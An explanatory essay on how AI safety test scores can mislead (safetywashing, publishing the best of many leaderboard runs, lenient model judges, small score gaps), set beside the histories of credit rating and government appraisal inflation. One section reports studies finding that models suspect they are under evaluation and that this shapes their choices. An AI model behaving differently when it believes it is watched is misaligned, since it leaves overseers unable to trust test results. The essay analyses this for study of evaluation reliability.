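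The match with general ability was 82 per cent for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, the ability tests matched one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these two tests just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

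Other tests gave very different results. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the answer its user prefers, got worse as ability rose, with a correlation of −67 per cent between test scores and ability. Two bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval, had correlations of only about 30 per cent. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, while the sycophancy test measures what it tends to do. They also warn against relying on this distinction without checking the numbers.

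BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has two sets of questions. In the first, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a member of some group is guessing from a stereotype. In the second, the text does contain the answer, and the model mostly has to read carefully. The correlation with general capability was −37 per cent for the first set and 77 per cent for the second. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second set as a safety result. BBQ is also part of HELM Safety, so it matters which questions a score includes.

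The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce the same correlations even if the tests measured safety well. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, are partial evidence against this explanation. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 70 per cent correlation with ability, which differences in later safety training can't explain.

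A high safety score can still be accurate when it closely matches ability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions does mislead people less, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. But a more capable system can also do more damage when misused, and a test that mostly tracks ability won't measure that risk.

These figures describe models from 2024, so they may not hold for today's. Saturation also makes correlation with ability a less reliable check. Once nearly every model scores 98 or 99 per cent, much of the remaining variation is chance, so the correlation will weaken even if ability produced the high scores. A low correlation on a saturated test therefore doesn't prove that the test measures something distinct from ability.

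### Publishing the best of several attempts

The best-documented case of developers choosing which scores to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Chatbot Arena measures what people like rather than what is safe, but a developer could also choose which safety scores to publish.

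Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

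To measure the advantage, the researchers secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The organisation that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. They were, with margins of about 20 points either way. But this random variation also lets a developer gain several places without improving anything, by publishing the higher-scoring of two identical copies.

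Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree most about how much private testing raises a developer's best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points with ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points with twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

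An 11-point lead is a tiny difference in quality. On the usual chess rating scale, it means winning about 51.6 per cent of decided contests. But leaderboard scores are so close together that 11 points could still move a model up a few places.

New votes remove the part of the gain that was luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That defence is fair for readers who want to know which model voters prefer, but weaker for those who treat the ranking as a measure of general quality, because a version can please voters without being better at anything else.

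Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on the leaderboard's data helps. Increasing the share of this data in a model's training set from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that imitates the leaderboard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

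The rules have changed since then, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force in April 2026, still lets any developer test several versions and receive the results privately. If the developer then releases a version, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived, which corrects for lucky results in testing. But the leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried and abandoned. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to stay public.

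Safety tests leave room for the same kind of choice. Developers save several versions of a model during training and release one. Anthropic says its reported results come from the final version unless it notes otherwise, which rules out combining the best scores of different versions. But if a developer uses its safety tests to choose the final version, some of that version's score will be luck, and comparing more versions increases the effect. Choosing the safest version is still right, but to report its safety accurately, the developer would need to test it again on new questions.

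### Lenient judges and unusual behaviour under test

A large test can produce far more answers than people have time to read, so researchers often have one language model grade another. MT-Bench, an 80-question test of conversation, is graded this way, using criteria meant to match human preferences. In Ren and colleagues' study, its scores had a 79 per cent correlation with general ability.

A lenient judge makes scores higher and also pushes them closer together. Suppose that a model's true share of safe answers is p, and that the judge passes every safe answer but also misses a share m of the unsafe ones. The reported score is then

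p + (1 − p)m.

If the judge misses half of the unsafe answers, a model that is safe 90 per cent of the time scores 95, and one that is safe 96 per cent of the time scores 98. The gap shrinks from six points to three. Evaluators could estimate the judge's miss rate by regrading a random sample of the answers it passed, and then correct the scores. This correction matters a great deal near the top, because a reported failure rate of 2 per cent would really be 4.

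A judge that gives higher scores to answers resembling its own could change the ranking by favouring models from its own developer. Testers could check for this by having judges from several companies grade the same answers and having people grade a sample. The model that asks the questions also needs checking. In Anthropic's conversation tests, a Claude model plays the user, and its attempts at manipulation may be less varied than those of real people.

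Even an accurate judge sees only how a model behaves during the test, and models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts that such a suspicion had influenced a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied AI agents that came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. This is the opposite of what we might expect if models behaved well only while someone was watching. The finding is convenient for a developer, and it covers only one kind of test.

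Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the agents only that the test was an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rates. Telling them its purpose changed the rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A test that reveals its purpose can therefore measure how well a model uses that information.

Monitoring models in real use would provide a check on test scores. But UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

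### How different are 98 and 99 per cent?

Suppose that two systems take a safety test of 500 questions, and that one scores 98 per cent and the other 99. The first failed ten questions and the second failed five. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 0.63 percentage points for the first system and 0.45 for the second. For the difference between them it is

√(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.99 × 0.01/500) ≈ 0.0077,

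or 0.77 points. The 95 per cent range for the true difference is about 1.96 times that on either side of the observed one point, so it runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.5. The system that scored 98 could be the safer one.

If both systems answered the same questions, a reader can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one failed and the other passed. The difference is clearest if the better system's five failures are all among the other's ten. The systems then differ on five questions, all in the better system's favour. Two equally safe systems that differed on five questions would still produce such a one-sided result one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual one-in-20 standard. Testers would need about 2,300 separate questions for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 98 and 99 per cent.

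A one-point gap can reflect a real difference if the test has enough questions. On Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, Opus 4.8 scored 1.1 points higher than Opus 5, and the margins of error were less than 0.2 points.

A one-point gap can matter a lot. If the scores are accurate and the questions resemble real use, a system that scores 98 per cent gives 20,000 unsafe answers per million such requests, twice as many as one that scores 99 per cent. Both scores are poor against attackers, who need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, it is 87 per cent. Even a perfect score on 500 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

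Sampling error accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test. If the judge missed half of the unsafe answers, the true scores would be nearer 96 and 98. An average can also hide very poor results in one subject. A buyer choosing between these two systems would learn more from reading the 15 failed answers than from comparing the percentages. Ten answers with slightly too much detail about drug doses might worry the buyer less than five with working instructions for a weapon.

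## What happened to credit ratings when issuers chose and paid the agencies?

When issuers chose and paid the credit rating agencies, ratings of complicated securities built from mortgages and other debts became badly inflated. The same agencies, paid the same way, did not badly inflate their ratings of ordinary US companies, and over long periods those ratings became stricter. Being paid by issuers gives an agency a reason to please them, but how far it gives in seems to depend on whether issuers can hide a bad rating and whether anyone else can check a good one.

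A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D for default. Most letter grades are divided into three steps called notches, such as A+, A and A−. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade, and the rest as speculative grade, or junk. Moody's and S&P have long dominated the business, and Fitch was a distant third until the 2000s.

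Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to pass reports on. An issuer now typically pays a large fee when it sells a bond and a smaller one each year afterward, and investors read the rating for free.

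### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

Rating shopping is when an issuer gets several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this can make published ratings too high even if every agency is honest. Honest agencies still make mistakes, some too generous and some too harsh, and the issuer publishes the rating with the most generous mistake.

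If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of two ratings will be 0.56s too high on average, the best of three 0.85s and the best of five 1.16s. AI developers that publish only their best Chatbot Arena score benefit from the same bias.

The bias is largest for the products that are hardest to rate, because the typical rating error, s, is largest for them. Suppose agencies are typically off by half a notch when they rate a large company with audited accounts, and by two notches for a new kind of mortgage security. If both issuers publish the best of three ratings, the company's will be about 0.4 notches too high and the security's about 1.7. An investor who compares the ratings will think the security is safer than a company of the same quality. Issuers therefore have a reason to make their products more complicated.

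Shopping helps an issuer even more when it only needs to clear a threshold. If a security's true quality is one standard deviation below the AAA line, a single honest agency will rate it AAA about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agency will do so is 40 per cent with three agencies and 58 per cent with five.

These figures overstate the bias if the agencies' errors are correlated. With a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. When agencies use similar methods and data, an issuer gains less by shopping among them, but the agencies will also make the same mistakes.

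Investors could correct for ratings shopping if they knew how many ratings the issuer had seen. The best of three ratings has a standard deviation about 0.75 times that of a single rating, so subtracting the average bias would give a more accurate estimate than one agency could provide. But investors seldom know how many ratings there were. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping and that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

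An issuer can't shop for a favourable rating if the agencies will publish theirs anyway. Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn found that the two agencies covered more than 99.95 per cent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. They can do this because public companies publish detailed accounts. For mortgage securities and similar products, the agencies needed data from the issuer, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the data.

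### When fees outweigh reputation

An agency may also inflate a rating on purpose to win or keep a client, which economists call catering. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when this is profitable. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency examines the investment, reaches the right conclusion with probability e, and proposes a rating. It collects a fee F only if the issuer agrees to publish the rating. No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns F only from good ratings.

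The agency's reputation restrains it. If an investment defaults and investors discover that the agency had privately thought it was bad, they ignore the agency from then on, and the agency loses future profits worth L.

Suppose the agency has concluded that an investment is bad. If it says so, it earns nothing today but keeps its future profits. If it gives a good rating instead, it earns F. The investment really is bad with probability e, and then defaults with probability p, so the agency expects to lose epL. It will inflate the rating if

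F > epL.

For example, suppose L is $50 million and e is 0.9. In a boom, when perhaps 10 per cent of bad investments default, inflating a rating costs the agency an expected $4.5 million, so a $5 million fee is enough to tempt it. In a slump, when 30 per cent default, the expected cost is $13.5 million, so the agency will rate honestly. This is one reason Bolton and colleagues predict more rating inflation in booms.

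The other reason is that booms may bring in more investors who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues call them trusting investors and suggest that pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on their returns may be an example. Other investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore ratings they expect to be inflated. So the most an issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on the share of trusting investors, α.

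Without a rating, the issuer can sell one unit of the investment to every investor at a price of V₀. With an inflated rating, it can sell two units to each trusting investor at a price of V_G, but nothing to the others. (V_G can be lower than V₀ because investors want a better return before they buy a second unit.) The issuer will therefore pay at most the difference, and the agency inflates if

2αV_G − V₀ > epL.

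Suppose V_G is 8.5, V₀ is 10.5, e is 0.95, p is 0.2 and L is 20. The expected loss of reputation is 3.8. If 70 per cent of investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth 1.4 to the issuer, and the agency stays honest. If 90 per cent are trusting, an inflated rating is worth 4.8, and the agency rates everything as good. Investors then learn nothing from the ratings, although the agency's analysis is right 95 per cent of the time.

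Agencies are more tempted to inflate ratings for large clients, because disappointing one could lose them many later fees. In a sample the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the deals in securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers.

Bolton and colleagues also found that competition can make ratings worse, even though each of two competing agencies can charge less for a good rating. The fee falls because a second good rating adds less to the investment's price than the first. But competition also leaves each agency with smaller future profits to protect, and it gives the issuer two chances of a favourable mistake. If two honest agencies are each right 90 per cent of the time, a bad investment has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one good rating, compared with 10 per cent from a single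 agency. Trusting investors never learn about the rating that the issuer rejected.

A second agency also produces useful information, and sophisticated investors can infer something from a missing rating. Still, the economists found that one agency served the market better than two over a broad range of conditions. They acknowledge that this result relies on a strong assumption, that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. In practice an agency can usually blame bad luck, so L is smaller than the agency's whole future business.

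Paying agencies upfront would solve only part of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies that issuers of certain mortgage securities would pay for an agency's work whatever it concluded. In the model, upfront payment ends catering but not shopping, because the issuer can still discard a rating it has paid for. Bolton and colleagues therefore also recommend that agencies disclose every rating they produce. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into its analysis, so someone would also have to oversee its methods.

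### When regulators rely on the rating

An inflated rating can be valuable even if investors know it is inflated. US rules have long tied the capital that banks and insurers must hold to the ratings of the securities they own, and have barred some investors from buying junk bonds. Suppose an insurer must hold $5 million of capital against a $500 million security if the security's rating is high, and $25 million if it is low. If capital costs 10 percentage points a year more than other funding, the high rating saves the insurer $2 million a year. The insurer will therefore pay more for the security, and the issuer can share the gain with the agency.

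Harris, Opp and Opp (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model this incentive with investors who have rational expectations, so none is naive. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency does better by giving high ratings than by paying to find out which securities deserve them. This is most likely with complex securities, because they cost the most to investigate.

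Rating inflation is harder to cure by educating investors when regulation rewards the rating itself. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, inflating ratings stops being profitable once enough investors see through it. But a buyer who gets a regulatory benefit from holding a AAA security may still want it, even knowing the rating is undeserved. The loss falls on the people the rules were meant to protect, such as an insurer's policyholders, who have no part in choosing the agency.

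### S&P's change of payer in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that made the bonds safer or riskier should have affected both agencies' ratings, so Moody's ratings provide a benchmark for S&P's.

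When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up one category. This lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year.

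S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was larger, either because the bonds probably brought it higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would have raised the other bonds' ratings too.

But higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reexamines both agencies' switches to charging issuers and reaches a much more favourable conclusion. After an agency switched, its ratings predicted default more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. When issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies also went on to earn higher profits. A likely explanation is that companies show confidential information to the agencies they hire, and those with good news have the most reason to share it.

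The two studies' findings are compatible. S&P's ratings rose, but if they also came to predict defaults better, at least part of the increase was a correction. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found among bonds doesn't settle this, because a company that pays a large fee may also give the agency more information. The most telling test would compare bonds that S&P rated more generously after 1974 with bonds that had the same rating before then. If the newer ones defaulted no more often, S&P's earlier ratings had been too harsh.

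### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings where they faced more competition.

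They found that the two agencies' ratings rose in industries where Fitch gained market share, and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

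Shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P would have rated the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, which corresponds to a lower L in the inequality above.

Becker and Milbourn tested another possible explanation, that Fitch grew fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict. They predicted defaults from accounting figures alone, and those predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. They also repeated the analysis using the market share Fitch would have been expected to gain given its position in 1995, which later events can't have influenced, and found an effect in the same direction.

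Even so, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also allowed for fixed differences between industries, so the dispute is about how to separate Fitch's influence from other changes in the industries it entered. The evidence that competition raised corporate ratings is therefore weak, but a null result on the level of ratings doesn't refute the separate finding that they lost predictive power.

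Competition has also improved ratings in at least one market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. Share analysts also seem to do better work when they face more competition, but the investors who use their forecasts pay them indirectly, and those forecasts can be checked within months, whereas a bond rating may take ten years or more to prove wrong.

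### AAA tranches above the agency's own model

The strongest evidence of rating inflation comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a fund that buys loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own notes in layers, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, the next takes losses only after the bottom one is wiped out, and so on. The top tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it if the loans don't all fail at once. Because buyers accept a lower return on AAA notes, the arranger wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

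Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three main agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share of notes that qualified for AAA under the agency's own computer model with the share that the agency rated AAA. The benchmark is the agency's calculation at the time, so the comparison doesn't rely on hindsight.

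In 84 per cent of cases, the agency rated a larger share of the CDO AAA than its model supported. On average it added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share, and it added the most to the CDOs that had done worst in the model.

| CDOs, by AAA share in the agency's model | AAA share in the model | Added by the agency | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
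| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

These adjustments raised the ratings and also compressed them. The gap between the weakest and the strongest fifth of CDOs was about 43 points in the agency's model, and the agency reduced it to 16. Investors who looked at the size of the AAA tranche would have missed most of the difference in risk shown by the agency's own model.

Analysts may have good reasons to override a model, such as a CDO's experienced manager or insurance against losses, which the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang tested for such reasons and found that they couldn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades by July 2009, though they should have held up as well as others if the adjustments had reflected real strengths.

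The agency also did not follow its own definition of AAA. Only 1.4 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met its published limit on default probability for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and with the proper limits, the notes rated AAA would have averaged BBB, just above junk, and the whole sample would have been worth about $86 billion less.

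Arrangers had unusual power over CDO ratings. Before they asked for a rating, they could run the agency's software for free and change the CDO until the software produced the result they wanted. If the agency's analysts still disagreed, the arranger could pay a small fee to end the contract and use another agency. The sale of the notes usually depended on the target rating, so a strict agency risked losing the entire deal.

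Ratings shopping, in which an issuer hides any rating it dislikes, doesn't explain the evidence alone. If both agencies were honest, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P would have passed two tests, whereas a tranche with only one AAA may have failed the other, so the tranches with two should default less often. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that they defaulted more often, even though investors paid extra for the second rating. It also reports that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions.

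After the housing market fell, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the final report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). This figure shows how wrong the ratings were, but not how much of the error came from catering to issuers. An agency with no conflict of interest would have made many of the same mistakes, because the agencies had little data on how subprime loans behave in a downturn, some borrowers and lenders had lied about the loans, and house prices fell across the country at once.

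There is also little direct proof of intent. The SEC reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that nothing showed misconduct by its analysts. But an agency can become lenient without anyone deciding to mislead investors if it promotes the analysts who close deals and gives good clients the benefit of the doubt. Griffin and Tang's comparison with the agency's own model is valuable because it measures leniency without having to prove intent.

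### Private ratings held by insurers

Similar concerns have returned with private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. These loans don't trade publicly, and US life insurers own a large amount of them. The insurers' capital requirements depend on designations from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, and an agency's rating can determine the designation. Many of these ratings are private, so the insurer and the regulators see them but other investors don't.

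Insurers reported fewer than 3,000 privately rated securities in 2019 and more than 8,000 in 2023. When NAIC analysts assessed a sample of these securities themselves, the private ratings were nearly three notches higher than theirs on average. In October 2025 the BIS warned that US life insurers' growing reliance on smaller agencies could inflate assessments of creditworthiness.

A three-notch gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the agencies are wrong. Regulators' analysts have their own reasons to be cautious, and they may have seen less information than the agency did. The sample was also small. Most of the loans are too recent for defaults to show which assessment was better, and the same was true of CDOs in 2006.

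### Corporate ratings that became stricter

For ordinary US companies, by contrast, the long-term trend in ratings was downward. Aysun Alp, in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* (2013), and Ramin Baghai, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo, in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (2014), used similar methods to measure it. They estimated how ratings depend on a company's characteristics, such as its size, debts and profits, and then what rating the same company would have received in different years.

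Baghai and colleagues found that a company with unchanged characteristics would have been rated about three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985, roughly the difference between A and BBB. Alp found that from 1985 to 2002, standards tightened for investment-grade companies but loosened for speculative-grade ones. From 2002 to 2007, while the CDO market boomed, standards for companies tightened overall by about a notch and a half.

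The timing suggests that public embarrassment contributed to it. The agencies had rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress and the SEC then examined the agencies' work, and losing credibility became a more immediate threat to them than losing a client.

Some of the apparent strictness may reflect changes in the quality of companies' accounts. Griffin and Tang cite a study by Jorion, Shi and Zhang that found no tightening after allowing for those changes. If companies had become better at making their accounts look healthy, an agency with constant standards would have given lower ratings than before to companies with the same reported figures.

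Ratings can also become misleading by drifting downward. Baghai and colleagues point out that defaults fell over the period, so the agencies tightened their ratings more than the risk justified. Investors seem to have noticed, because they charged the most affected companies less interest than others with the same rating. Those companies also borrowed less and grew more slowly. This downward drift happened even though the rated companies paid for the ratings and would have preferred higher ones.

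Corporate ratings can have become stricter overall even if competition from Fitch made them more lenient. Standards could have tightened in every industry, but by less where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn compared industries with one another and removed any trend that all of them shared, so their study doesn't show that corporate ratings as a whole drifted upward.

Other evidence also suggests that reputation restrained the agencies in this market. Becker and Milbourn describe a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, in which Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Several other studies looked for rating shopping in corporate bonds and found none.

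### The case for letting issuers pay

Issuer payment has advantages that would be lost if investors paid instead. When issuers pay, everyone can read the ratings. An agency funded by subscriptions has to keep its ratings from spreading, so people who can't afford them go without. Issuers also give confidential information to agencies they hire, which may explain why default predictions improved in the 1970s.

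Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* that ratings paid for by companies can make those companies better run. In their model, a company's output is the sum of its owner-manager's effort and "fundamentals", which are factors outside his control. A rating agency observes a signal about each and decides how much weight to give each signal in its rating. The manager may have to sell his shares before the output is known, so he cares how the rating affects the share price.

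Investors pay for information that helps them trade. They can already work out how much effort a manager in that position will choose, so they want to learn about the fundamentals instead. An agency that sells to investors therefore gives effort no weight. A manager who slacks off then gets the same rating as one who works hard, and the same price if he sells before the results come in, so he has less reason to work.

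An agency that sells to the company combines the signals about fundamentals and effort into one rating. Investors pay attention to the rating because it reveals something about the fundamentals, and because effort also counts toward it, working harder raises the price. Investors would ignore a rating based on effort alone, so working harder would not raise the price. In the model, the rating that is most informative about a company's value produces the least effort.

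Chaigneau and Sahuguet adapt the argument to credit ratings, where a better rating lets a company refinance its debt on better terms. A manager who knows that the agency will notice prudent decisions has more reason to make them. Chaigneau and Sahuguet conclude that forcing agencies to charge investors would have a drawback that earlier analyses overlooked. Competition can also do harm, because an agency may redesign its ratings to keep a rival out, and this reduces effort even if the rival never enters.

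This is a theoretical possibility, and nobody has measured its size. It also makes the strongest case for issuer payment where managers can change a rating through their actions. A company can reduce its debts after a poor rating, but a CDO has no workforce to motivate. Its arrangers responded to the ratings by adjusting the tranches until they passed the rating software, so the effort that an inflated rating encourages may go into getting the rating.

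Removing issuer payment might also achieve less than its critics expect. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that there is ample evidence of ratings shopping and that shopping leads agencies to inflate ratings, but he argues that critics are wrong to assume ratings would be accurate without issuer payment. Investors don't always want strict ratings either. An insurer that can hold less capital when its bonds are rated higher has a reason to prefer lenient ratings, so it would be a poor choice to pay the agencies.

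### What separated the inflated markets from the strict ones

Issuers paid in both markets, so the difference must lie elsewhere.

| | US corporate bonds | CDOs and mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|
| Could the issuer prevent a rating? | Rarely, because Moody's and S&P rated public bonds anyway | Yes, by withholding data or going to another agency |
| Could outsiders check it? | Yes, against audited accounts and market prices | Hardly, because the products were complex and seldom traded |
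| Was there a track record? | Decades of defaults | A few years of data, mostly from a rising housing market |
| Who were the clients? | Many companies, each a small share of revenue | About a dozen arrangers with most of the deals |
| Could the issuer design the product to fit the rating? | Only by changing how the company was run or financed | Yes, using the agency's own software |

All five conditions differed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. If Becker and Milbourn are right, corporate ratings lost predictive power under competition even though issuers couldn't shop for ratings, which suggests that preventing issuers from hiding ratings isn't enough. CDO tranches with two AAA ratings also did worse than those with one, so requiring a second opinion may not help when the second agency wants the same client.

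Regulators relied on ratings in both markets, so their reliance can't be the whole explanation either. It probably did more damage where the other safeguards were missing. Investors could check a company's generous rating against its accounts, but investors in a CDO often had little information besides the rating.

Private credit looks more like the right-hand column. The loans rarely trade, the ratings are often secret, and a borrower or fund can usually choose among agencies. An AI certifier would be in a similar position if the developer supplied most of the evidence and could keep a failed inspection secret.

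## Why do managers and customers inflate ratings when nobody pays them to?

Managers and customers inflate ratings because an honest low mark is unpleasant or troublesome to give, while an undeserved high mark mostly harms whoever relies on it later. A manager who marks an employee down can expect an argument, perhaps an appeal, and months of working with a discouraged colleague. Ratings can therefore rise until nearly everyone is near the top.

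### High marks in the US government

The US government rates its senior executives every year on five levels, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". From 2010 to 2013, about 85 per cent of them got one of the top two ratings. In 2023 about 96 per cent did, and fewer than 0.5 per cent fell below the middle level, "Fully Successful". These figures come from *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), a regulation from the federal Office of Personnel Management.

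OPM cites the Department of Veterans Affairs as an example, saying that 80 per cent of its executives got one of the top two ratings in 2014, the year of a national scandal over manipulated records of how long patients had waited for care. But OPM took the figure from a January 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office, whose government-wide data end in 2013, so managers may have given these ratings before the scandal broke. The figure was also slightly below the government average, which further weakens the example. Still, ratings this high gave little warning of trouble in the department.

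Ordinary staff also get high marks. According to OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), 42.7 per cent of staff rated on a five-level scale got the top rating in 2024, and 21.7 per cent got the second-highest. On a four-level scale, the shares were 55.4 and 34.2 per cent.

These ratings are crowded, but they show less sign of drift than the executives' ratings. In 2013 about 61 per cent of permanent staff got one of the top two ratings, and from 2022 to 2024 about 64 per cent of those on the five-level scale did. The comparison is rough because the 2013 figure covers every scale. The five-level ratings still sort employees into three large groups, but they hardly ever identify a poor performer, since only 0.5 per cent of employees were rated below "Fully Successful".

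High ratings alone don't prove inflation, and OPM's other evidence is mixed. In the government's 2024 staff survey, only 47 per cent of employees agreed that their work unit recognises differences in performance in a meaningful way, the lowest score for any question. But that was up from about a third between 2010 and 2017, and the share should have fallen if managers had been making fewer distinctions. OPM was also arguing for a cap on top ratings, as it now has for executives, so it had a reason to make the figures look as bad as possible.

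### What a low mark costs the rater

At OPM, 82 per cent of staff got one of the top two ratings in 2024. The agency's director, Scott Kupor, explains in *(Not) Managing Performance* (2025) that OPM barred anyone with a 3, the middle rating, from receiving an annual bonus. A manager who thought an employee had done the job well, but no more than that, had to choose between inflating the rating and denying the bonus.

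Lower ratings cause managers more trouble. A 1 or a 2 can lead to a formal improvement plan and then an attempt to dismiss the employee, which may involve the manager in paperwork and depositions. Kupor says the government employs the equivalent of more than 1,500 full-time lawyers for such cases, although it dismisses very few people for poor performance. Some managers also give little feedback during the year, and Kupor accepts that a sudden 1 or 2 would then be unfair.

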